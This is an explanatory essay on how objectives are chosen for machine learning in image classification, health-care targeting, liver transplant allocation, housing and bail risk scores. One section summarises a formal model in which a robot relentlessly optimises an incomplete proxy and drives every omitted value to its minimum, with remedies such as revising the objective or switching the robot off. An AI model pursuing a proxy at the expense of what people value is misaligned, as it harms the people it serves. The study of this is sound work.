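# Choosing an objective for AI in weapons, criminal risk assessment and resource allocation

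## Why accuracy works as a target for classifying images

A machine learning system is a program that people fit to data instead of writing out rule by rule. They pick a formula that scores its output, and a computer adjusts the program's internal numbers until the score stops improving. Picking the formula is a fairly minor technical step for a program that sorts photographs, but it involves a moral and legal judgement when the output helps decide whom a missile hits, who waits for trial in jail or who gets the next available flat. In those cases the formula has to set how much one harm counts against another. Some researchers conclude that no single formula should govern such decisions. Others answer that every policy already trades some goals against others, and that people can at least dispute a trade-off that is written down.

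Image classification is a good starting point because most of the problems that arise in weapons, criminal risk assessment and resource allocation are absent or mild there. The usual score, accuracy, is just the number of images classified correctly divided by the total.

### Scoring a classifier

An objective function is the formula that engineers set a system to maximise or minimise. If lower scores are better, they call it a loss function. Whether they maximise or minimise makes little difference. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, advises anyone who would rather maximise to flip the function's sign. Economists and philosophers use a similar function, the utility function, which ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

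A ranking of this kind is a total order, which Eckersley (2019) defines by three properties in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. For any two options, one is at least as good as the other (totality). If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity). If A and B are each at least as good as the other, they count as equal (antisymmetry). Ordinary numbers have these properties, so anyone who scores each option with a single number gets a total order, intentionally or not. A total order doesn't allow two outcomes to be incomparable.

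Now suppose someone wants a program that picks out photographs of cats, and has 100 photographs to test it on. People have already looked at each photograph and written down whether it shows a cat. Their answer is the ground truth, the label that the tester treats as correct when scoring a prediction. Thirty of the photographs show a cat, and the program's answers come out like this:

| | Ground truth: cat | Ground truth: no cat | Total |
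|---|---|---|---|
| Program answers "cat" | 24 true positives | 4 false positives | 28 |
| Program answers "no cat" | 6 false negatives | 66 true negatives | 72 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A false positive is a "yes" that should have been a "no", here a photograph without a cat that the program put among the cats. A false negative is a cat that it missed. Accuracy is the share of right answers:

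accuracy = (24 + 66) / 100 = 0.90

*Supervised Learning Foundations*, another textbook chapter, reaches the same figure using the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. The average loss is (4 + 6) / 100 = 0.10, and accuracy is one minus this average. During training, engineers usually minimise a smoother loss, often log loss, which is −log p when the program gave probability p to the correct answer. For accuracy, an answer counts as correct whether the program gave the right label a probability of 51% or 90%, but the log loss, using base 2, is 0.97 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

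A second program that misses only one of the 30 cats but wrongly flags nine other photographs also makes ten mistakes, so it also scores 0.90. Someone hunting for a lost cat would prefer the second program, and someone making a cat calendar might prefer the first. Accuracy doesn't account for these preferences because it counts both kinds of mistake equally, but few people mind when the program is only sorting a photo album.

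### Why the target is easy to state

The simplicity comes more from the task than from the mathematics, first because people mostly agree on the label. The standard test for image classifiers has been ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs filed under headings from WordNet, a database of English words. An annual contest that began in 2010 used about 1,000 of those headings. Its organisers paid online workers to say whether a photograph showed the named thing, and kept the photograph if a convincing majority said yes (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Finer categories took more votes, so a photograph might need five to be labelled a Burmese cat but far fewer to be labelled a cat. When the organisers checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found five mistakes, so 99.7% of the labels were correct.

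The correct label for a photograph does not depend on what the program does. A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat whatever the program answers, so one answer key can score every contestant. The competition's organisers used the same test photographs for every entry from 2012 to 2014 and withheld the labels.

Counting every error equally also loses little. The organisers tried a score in which the penalty for a mistake depended on where the two categories stood in WordNet's hierarchy, so that confusing two breeds of dog could be penalised less than confusing a dog with a lorry. It ranked the entries in the same order as plain counting, and they dropped it.

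Finally, a wrong label, such as "greyhound" for a whippet, does not by itself deprive anyone of anything or make the label on any other photograph worse.

Under these conditions, optimising for a single number worked well. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports the top-5 error of the contest's winning entries, which is the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. This error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired that part of the contest because there was little left to measure.

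### When the output is a decision about a person

Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions in the strict sense, and singles out weapons, criminal risk assessment and the allocation of scarce resources as areas where the design itself calls for trading some people's lives or welfare against others'. None of the four conditions that make photographs an easy case holds in these areas.

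A weapon that classifies someone as a combatant may destroy the evidence that would have shown whether it was right. Soldiers and lawyers can also dispute who is a combatant, and killing a civilian is a different kind of mistake from sparing a fighter. A judge who jails a defendant because of a high risk score never learns what that person would have done if released. The score also depends on someone's contestable choice of which offences count as dangerous. A score that is wrongly high takes months of liberty from a harmless person, while the opposite mistake leaves a victim exposed. An agency that moves one patient up a waiting list moves another down, which changes how both fare. People disagree about whether the place should go to the sickest patient or the one who would gain most, and the same mistake may kill one patient and only inconvenience another.

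The label's dependence on the decision is the easiest of these failures to overlook. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes it with notation from statistics, in which Y(1) is what happens if the authority acts and Y(0) is what happens if it does not. For the cat photograph, the two are identical. For a defendant, they can differ a great deal, since detention can rule out a new offence. The records only ever contain one of them. The other is the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the authority had decided differently. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) adds that a higher bail amount, set because a tool predicted reoffending, can itself make reoffending more likely. The tool could then look accurate partly because its own output helped cause the event it predicted.

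Counting all errors alike also causes problems as soon as the errors matter. *Supervised Learning Foundations* gives an example with 1,100 cases, of which 100 are positive. Suppose the positives are people with a dangerous disease. One predictor finds 98 of them and raises 200 false alarms, so it is right in 898 cases, an accuracy of 82%. Another answers "negative" every time and finds none of them, but its accuracy is 91%. Anyone who chose the more accurate predictor would send every sick person home. To avoid this, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. This cost ratio can't be derived from the data.

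### Photographs are harder than they look

The contrast is one of degree and of stakes, since each of the four conditions also gives way somewhere for photographs.

Agreement on the label is the best studied. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each label selected for checking. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, an estimated 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% in QuickDraw (doodles). About 6% were wrong in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs researchers normally test on. These are minimum estimates, because nobody checked the labels that the program didn't flag.

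People who have since checked the whole ImageNet validation set found about twice as many mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the labels are wrong. It also reports that a third of the photographs show things from several categories, and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the thousand. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) leaves out the photographs on which annotators were unsure, and finds that 11.1% of labels are wrong based on the same relabelling and 15.7% based on an older one. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of photographs.

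Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, describe a checking process that probably explains part of the contest organisers' 99.7% figure. Workers saw one proposed label and had to accept or reject it without seeing alternatives. Someone who sees a kayak beside the word "canoe" will often accept the label, and in the validation set every photograph labelled "canoe" is in fact of a kayak. Other disputes have no right answer because the categories overlap. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate categories, and so are "tabby" and "tiger cat", though most dictionaries define a tiger cat as a kind of tabby. The "tiger cat" photographs also include many tigers. When Kisel and colleagues gathered earlier attempts to correct the labels, the studies that had reviewed the images gave identical labels for only 33% of the validation set.

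The share of wrong labels depends heavily on how finely the classes are divided. Whether a picture shows a cat is among the easiest questions for a labeler. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten broad classes, Northcutt and colleagues count 0.54% of labels as wrong, and Guo counts 0.8%. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 5.85% are wrong.

Accuracy still works as a target despite these errors, but it is less reliable for comparing the best systems. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the ranking of the models they compared unchanged, but that larger networks had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. On the mislabelled photographs, the larger networks scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels and lower against the corrected ones. So even in image classification, a system can improve on the stated objective while getting worse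 at what people wanted from it. Guo examined the 1,892 photographs that every one of 66 standard classifiers got wrong. Where annotators had reached a decision, the label was wrong in 61% of cases.

Image labels are not wholly independent of the models. The annotators who worked for Volkov and colleagues could see suggestions from image models as they labelled, and the researchers concede that this may have influenced them. That influence is weak compared with the effect of detention on the outcome recorded for a defendant. An annotator in doubt can check the photograph again, and in one case the team traced a picture of a snake to the wildlife biologist behind it and settled the species. There is no similar way to check what a person detained last year would have done if released. Statisticians can estimate it from similar people whom judges did release, but, as Liu and colleagues stress,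 only under assumptions that the data sometimes cannot test.

A 2015 case failed to meet the other two conditions, that all errors are equally bad and that a wrong label hurts nobody. Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer, found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "Gorillas" (CBS News, *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*). Google said it was "appalled", and Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, described the fault as one of those "you 'never' want to see happen" (BBC, *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, 2015). An accuracy score counts this mistake the same as labelling a whippet a greyhound. The label was also a racist insult, which did harm without anyone making a further decision based on it.

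Google responded by stopping the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, as *Where have the gorillas gone?* (Grant and Hill, 2023) recounts. Eight years later the block was apparently still there. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) describes a New York Times test in which a search for gorillas in Google Photos found none, and Apple's app returned results only where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. In the terms of the cat table, Google accepted a false negative on every real gorilla to rule out one kind of false positive. It could do this because leaving a photo unlabelled makes almost nobody worse off. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant has no equivalent option, since declining to detain someone means releasing them.

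## When the predicted quantity stands in for the goal: health care, transplants and housing

An agency with more applicants than places also has to decide who gets the next place and who waits, so it must rank the applicants. Software does this by giving each one a score.

Often nobody has recorded the quantity an agency most wants to know, such as how much a particular patient would gain from extra nursing. Developers therefore train the model to predict something that the files do contain. This measured quantity is the model's target variable, and it is also a proxy if people use it in place of the thing they care about. Health spending can serve as a proxy for illness, and rearrest as a proxy for crime.

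A model can predict a proxy perfectly and still rank people badly. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives beside a hospital and the other has to take two buses to reach it and often doesn't go. Next year the first patient's care will cost $9,000 and the second's $6,000. A model that predicts both amounts to the dollar will rank the first patient higher. More data won't fix this, because the difference in the bills is real. The accuracy score won't reveal the problem either, because testers compute it against the same bills.

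### Spending in place of illness

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the most widely used health care algorithms. Outside researchers can usually see only the output of a commercial product, which lets them document a disparity but not explain it. This team had the inputs, the scores, the objective and the patients' later medical records, all from one large academic hospital.

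The main sample covered 2013 to 2015 and contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. Each year the software scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score to see whether they were equally ill, first by counting active chronic conditions and then by using blood pressure readings and laboratory results.

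At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software did not use race as an input. Its developers designed it to predict total medical spending in the coming year, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust in the clinic. Because of this spending gap, a model that predicted spending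 accurately would understate how ill Black patients were.

The paper contains two estimates of what a correction would do, and they are easy to confuse. For the larger one, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could make this swap in advance, because it relies on knowing how ill people turned out to be.

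For the smaller estimate, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data and changed only the target variable, a method a developer could copy. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients with the top 3% of scores. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, their share was 26.7%.

People who defend predictive tools can fairly cite this result. The fault lay in the choice of what to predict, and changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, even though the model didn't use race as an input. The chronic-conditions model also remained fairly good at identifying patients with high spending. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those the cost model ranked highest.

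Human review achieved much less. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn names at random within each band of scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the most chronic conditions.

Predicting spending made some sense, since one purpose of these programmes is to save money. The Society of Actuaries, too, judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

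Counting chronic conditions is a better target, but a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. A larger problem is that the health systems wanted to find the patients who would gain most from the programme, and none of these targets measures that gain. Instead of estimating the programme's effect on each person, the health systems assumed that the sickest people gain the most, and then used spending to find the sickest. Counting illnesses is a better way to find them, but it still relies on the assumption that they gain the most.

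### Greatest need and greatest benefit

Need, in this sense, is how badly someone will fare without help, and benefit is how much difference the help makes. Need therefore depends only on Y(0), the outcome if the authority does nothing, while benefit depends on the gap between Y(0) and Y(1), the outcome if it acts.

In an invented example, two homeless families need the same subsidised flat. Without it, the first family has a 70% chance of being homeless again within two years. With it, the chance is still 60%, because most of the family's troubles have little to do with rent. The second family's chance falls from 45% to 10%. An agency that ranks by need gives the flat to the first family, and an agency that ranks by benefit gives it to the second, even if both use the same perfect forecasts. The expected number of families homeless again is 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 when ranking by need and 0.70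 + 0.10 = 0.80 when ranking by benefit.

*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that about a quarter of the algorithms it covered allocate housing or other services directly. Others only predict who is at risk of harm, but their designers then treat a high risk as a reason to serve someone first. Designers need to justify this priority, because a person at very high risk may gain little from the service on offer.

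Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, urges designers to read the political philosophy of "local justice", which studies how societies have framed the objectives for distributing particular goods. Computer scientists have proposed objectives for allocating housing, organs and donated food that try to combine fairness, efficiency and the preferences of those involved. Das argues that institutions were settling such questions long before they used software to allocate these goods.

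In *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), Kube, Das, Fowler and Vorobeychik asked non-experts recruited online which homeless households should get limited housing help. When participants saw vulnerability or likely outcomes as numbers, they were remarkably consistent, each favouring either the more vulnerable households or those that would make best use of the help. But earlier exposure to predicted outcomes led participants to switch from favouring vulnerability to favouring outcomes about a third of the time. Adding risk predictions to a household's description strengthened people's existing preferences, so those who favoured vulnerability chose the more vulnerable household more often, and those who favoured outcomes chose it less often.

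The participants had no experience of the work and nothing at stake, so caseworkers might behave differently. Still, if an agency asks the public to choose its objective, the answer may depend on which forecasts the questionnaire includes.

Recent evidence favours helping the people who would benefit most, where an agency can estimate that benefit. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials, which make the effect of help measurable by assigning it by chance. Choosing people by predicted risk almost always did worse than choosing them by estimated effect, even when the estimates were biased. This held even for a policymaker who puts extra weight on helping people at high risk. Few agencies have trial data, though, and without it they must infer the effect by comparing people who differ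 in ways the records may not show.

### A liver score built on benefit

Liver transplantation shows what happens when an agency targets benefit directly. Most countries have ranked patients mainly by urgency, using a simple score called MELD that predicts who will die while waiting. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has used a Transplant Benefit Score, which combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

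NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, had considered three goals. A patient guide by the charity British Liver Trust explains these goals, which "would each pick a different person". Under need, the sickest patient goes first. Under utility, the liver goes to whoever will live longest after the operation. Under benefit, it goes to whoever will gain the most extra days of life from it. In a simulation described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, analysts compared all three with the existing arrangements, under which each transplant unit chose among its own patients. Allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life overall.

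The scheme works like this for an adult who is not in immediate danger:

1. A liver becomes available from a donor who has died after a brain injury. (Livers from donors whose hearts stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Children and people with sudden liver failure are on separate priority lists.)
2. A random draw sends about one liver in ten to patients with rarer conditions, for whom the scheme looks at waiting time instead of predicted survival.
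3. For the rest of the national list, one statistical model estimates each patient's chance of being alive at every point over the next five years without a transplant.
4. A second model estimates the same chances if the patient receives this particular liver.
5. The software adds up each set of chances to get an expected survival time, which can't exceed five years, and subtracts one from the other.
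6. The patient with the largest difference gets the offer. If the doctors turn it down, the liver goes to someone else.

In symbols, with S₁(t) for the chance of being alive after t years with the transplant and S₀(t) for the chance without it:

score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

The British Liver Trust describes it more simply, as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. Both descriptions leave out survival beyond five years.

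Consider a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old who both match the same liver. These figures are invented:

| Expected years of life | 25-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with transplant | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without transplant | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| **Gain within five years** | **2.0** | **3.0** |
| Whole lifetime, with transplant | 38 | 15 |
| Whole lifetime, without transplant | 4 | 1.5 |
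| **Gain over whole lifetime** | **34** | **13.5** |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 25-year-old stands to gain 20 more years from it than the older patient does. The score counts only 4.8 of the 38 years that the younger patient could expect to live after a transplant. The younger patient is also likely to survive longer without one (4 years), and the score counts 2.8 of those years against them.

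The limit also makes the score, which its designers intended as a measure of benefit, behave more like a measure of need. Doctors put people on the list only if they expect them to live at least five years after a transplant, so the first term is close to its maximum for almost everyone. Most of the variation between patients must then come from the second term, survival without a transplant.

There are still reasons for a limit. A 40-year forecast would have to rely on data from patients who had their operations 40 years ago, when the surgery and the drugs were different. And if the score counted whole lifetimes, youth could outweigh almost every medical fact about a patient, which many people would also find unfair.

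A longer window does not always favour the young, either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who did and did not have transplants over a period well beyond five years. Those aged 18 to 29 gained 4.93 years, less than the 6.43 years gained at 30 to 49 or the 6.30 at 50 to 69. The youngest group lived longest after a transplant, but also lived longest without one, 7.64 years on average. These averages also count only the years before a cut-off, so they still miss most of a young recipient's later life, and the patients who received transplants may have differed from the others to begin with.

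### What the scheme did, and what changed

The complaint about age has come most insistently from people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. Only a transplant can save their lives. In September 2025, the charity PSC Support wrote in its *NLOS* response to a draft review of the scheme that these patients commonly report longer waits than others, and that the review committee had linked the disadvantage to the weight the scheme gives to age. The committee recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an "unadjusted variable".

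Liver cancer poses a different problem, because a patient with a tumour may have a liver that still works fairly well, in which case the usual blood tests don't show the danger. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme update*, a 2020 paper for the scheme's advisers, records that the monitoring committee had raised concerns about how many offers were going to patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Under urgency-based systems elsewhere, cancer patients have tended to do better than others. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that they still have shorter waits, higher transplant rates and fewer deaths, and proposes using one model to score both groups by benefit.

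That proposal depends on predicting survival after a transplant, which the paper says is possible. The British Liver Trust tells patients that survival is difficult to predict, and calls benefit the hardest of the three goals to check. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients and students, likewise describes the lack of an accurate measure as the main obstacle to using benefit as the goal. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as accurate. A model can be right on average for a large group but still poorly predict which of two patients will live longer, which is the comparison that allocation depends on.

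The results since 2018 don't show the clear fall in deaths that the simulation predicted. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of these years, so the figures don't show that the score failed.

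The scheme has changed several times. Its statisticians built the original models in 2014 and re-estimated them in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion by the monitoring committee and the scheme's advisers, they set the factor for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, even though it was statistically significant. This shows that the people running a score can decide a useful predictor shouldn't count.

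A full review followed in 2025. In April a group of patient charities, in a joint statement published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asked NHS Blood and Transplant to have the calculation peer reviewed and to share it openly. By September the draft recommendations, as PSC Support describes them, went well beyond repairing the formula:

- The score should be based on need, and should take in quality of life and clinical facts beyond the existing urgency score.
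- Patients with cancer and with the rarer conditions should join a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
- Patients should have a way to appeal, and there should be a tool for calculating scores.

In December, Manas (2025) announced in the transplant service's newsletter, *Medical Director Bulletin*, that the committee had finished its work and that implementation would come next.

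The committee therefore proposed a different goal, rather than only asking for a more accurate estimate of benefit or a longer window. That goal will also be hard to measure. The committee accepted that the risk of death doesn't capture need by itself, and both it and PSC Support say that validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting are lacking. Health economists combine length and quality of life in one unit, the quality-adjusted life year, but using it requires first measuring quality of life.

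### What an incomplete objective can cost

The liver score leaves out quality of life and everything after year five, and any replacement will leave out something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to determine when such an omission does serious harm.

In the model, a person cares about L features of the world, and their utility rises whenever any of these improves. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can improve only if another gets worse. The person can act only through a machine, here called a robot. They give the robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the features, where J is smaller than L, and the robot keeps pushing the proxy as high as it will go. The person knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

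The paper's example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, which reaches that limit and gives a utility of 20. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement quality. It does so by raising each of them to √50, about 7.1, and letting the other two fall to zero. This proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

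Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature that the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could score better by giving up a little of an omitted feature and using the freed resources to improve a feature in the proxy.

The second result is that continued optimisation of any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person below any given level of utility, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (More exactly, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means that it doesn't stretch off to infinity.) Diminishing returns on every feature, with some further technical conditions, guarantee this. The second is that an omitted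 feature can fall far enough. When both hold, choosing different features for the proxy or a different optimisation method doesn't prevent the loss. The first condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can maximise some incomplete proxies without ruining the person.

In the model, choosing a better target variable does not fix the problem unless the new target is complete. But the robot in the model never stops and can reshape everything the person values, whereas a transplant score only changes the order of a list. Reordering a list can't reduce a patient's quality of life without limit to gain a few more days on the proxy. In the paper's recommender example, utility rises for a while before it falls, so an incomplete proxy can do good if the system pursuing it has limited power. Predicting illness instead of spending is a real improvement in that setting, and the theorem gives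 no reason to dismiss it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the work among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises a misspecified objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing any feature that the proxy omits, so that any gain on the proxy is a true gain. They admit that this is hard, because the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

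The other is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. Revision alone doesn't guarantee improvement, because a badly behaved robot could ruin an omitted feature for a tiny gain before the first revision. The only safe response to such a robot is to switch it off at once. Improvement is guaranteed if the robot wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from omitted features goes into the proxy, and if the person builds each proxy from the features that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Small steps then make things better, and the person updates the list before the robot goes too far. If the robot also leaves the omitted features unchanged at each step, and the person always includes the most and the least valuable features in the proxy, the process ends in the best state available.

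All of this depends on the revisions keeping pace with the system. The liver scheme's advisers had agreed to update the models regularly, but the first re-estimate came four and a half years after the scheme's launch. In its response to the review, PSC Support complained that the advisers had also agreed to other adjustments, which had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

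## The cost of each kind of error: bail and criminal risk scores

A transplant service can offer each liver to the patient who scores highest, because somebody will get it. A judge at a bail hearing has no fixed number of places to fill, and decides separately for each defendant whether to release them or jail them until trial. A risk score gives the judge a probability, such as a 30% chance that the defendant will offend if released. To turn this into a decision, the judge needs a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

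### From a probability to a decision

Let p be the probability that a defendant will offend if released. Detaining someone who would have done no harm is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Releasing someone who goes on to offend is a false negative, with cost C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

expected cost of detaining = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of releasing = p × C_FN

Detaining is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

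detain if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Here is the rule for a defendant with a 30% risk, under two opposite views of which mistake is worse:

| | Wrongful detention is ten times worse | Wrongful release is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| C_FP and C_FN | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 |
| Threshold | 10/11 = 91% | 1/11 = 9% |
| Expected cost of detaining | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
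| Expected cost of releasing | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Decision | Release | Detain |

People who hold these two views can accept the same forecast and still reach opposite decisions. A better model would make them agree only if it moved the estimate below 9% or above 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is also the cut-off that maximises accuracy. Anyone who builds a bail tool for accuracy is therefore treating the two errors as equally bad.

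*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, suggests that some of the ideological differences between judges can also be read as differences over which error is worse. On this reading, stricter judges accept more false positives to avoid false negatives, more lenient judges do the opposite, and neither group is necessarily irrational.

The formula leaves out the harm and expense of a correct detention, although jail is expensive and harms people who would have offended as well as those who wouldn't. If every detention counts as equally bad, whether or not the defendant would have offended, the threshold becomes C_FP / C_FN. The threshold is 10% when a wrongful release is ten times as bad as a wrongful detention. When a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold is above 100%, so the judge should never detain anyone.

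### Ratios that officials have chosen

The best documented choice of a cost ratio comes from Philadelphia, whose probation and parole department supervised about 50,000 people in the 2000s. A typical officer had 150 to 200 people and saw most of them once a month. In 2005 the department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast who among those it supervised would commit murder, so it could concentrate staff on them. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) fitted a model to 30,000 cases. Within two years, prosecutors had charged 322 of the 30,000, about 1.1%, with murder or attempted murder.

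The researchers asked the department's administrators how bad each error would be. Missing a future murderer seemed much worse to them than flagging the wrong person, who would only get closer supervision and more services, which "might be a good idea regardless". When pressed for a number, they generally agreed that it was about ten times as bad, which the formula turns into a threshold of 9%. That threshold is for closer supervision and can't simply be applied to jail decisions, where a false positive does far more harm.

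The department's choice of ratio also depended on its staffing, not only on how bad officials thought it was to miss an offender. Before live forecasting began in 2009, the department widened the target to include other serious crimes, such as robbery and rape. A trial model with a ratio of ten to one then put far more people in the high-risk group than officers could supervise. Managers had worked out that they could handle at most about 15% of cases at that level, so they revised the ratio over several rounds. A later model made 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives on the data used to build it, a ratio of 2.6 to one.

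Seed (2009) pointed out in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, a letter about the murder forecasts, that counting errors like this is not the same as applying a cost ratio. By Seed's account, Berk and colleagues took the ten-to-one ratio as met because their model made about ten false positives for each false negative. But those totals depend on how rare the crime is and how well the model distinguishes high-risk people from low-risk people. Under the formula, the department should flag each person whose own risk is above 9.09%, however many errors of each kind result.

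Seed's arithmetic is unflattering to the model. Among the cases that the researchers had kept back for testing, it missed 198 of the 348 people whom prosecutors later charged, and it wrongly flagged 2,193 others. With one false positive as the unit of cost:

using the model = 2,193 + (10 × 198) = 4,173

flagging nobody = 10 × 348 = 3,480

By the officials' own ratio, the department would have done better to ignore the forecasts, because only about 6% of the people flagged went on to face a charge, below the 9% threshold. The model breaks even at a ratio of about 15 to one. Seed wrongly took a false positive to mean needless imprisonment, but the calculation holds for any kind of false positive. If the officials thought extra supervision was nearly harmless, a ratio above 15 to one may have reflected their view better than the one they gave.

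Forecasters have used different ratios for other decisions. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) weights the errors in the opposite direction, treating a wrong prediction that someone will miss court as twice as bad as a wrong prediction that they will appear. This gives a threshold of 67%, and the paper describes the ratio as broadly consistent with what the people involved wanted. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), the officials responsible for arraignments, a defendant's first court hearings, provisionally counted all errors equally and left the final ratio for later. Analysts can also adopt equal costs without meaning to, because ordinary statistical software uses them by default, as the 2014 paper points out.

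Departments can also use forecasts to decide who needs less attention. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) describes a large city department that used a model to identify 1,559 low-risk people at the start of their probation. Under the lighter supervision the department tried, an officer's caseload rose from about 150 people to 400. The serious mistake in this case is to put a dangerous person in the low-risk group.

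### What the records leave out

Even a well-chosen cost ratio applies only to the errors that people can count, and criminal records make a poor answer key.

Criminal records contain arrests and charges, which are proxies for crime. Berk and colleagues chose to predict murder partly because it is unusually well recorded, since bodies and gunshots attract witnesses. Even so, fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead to an arrest, while police in England and Wales usually solved over 90%. If police never catch a murderer, the data record that person as harmless, and a correct warning about them counts as a false positive. For lesser offences, the records also depend on where police patrol and what they choose to pursue.

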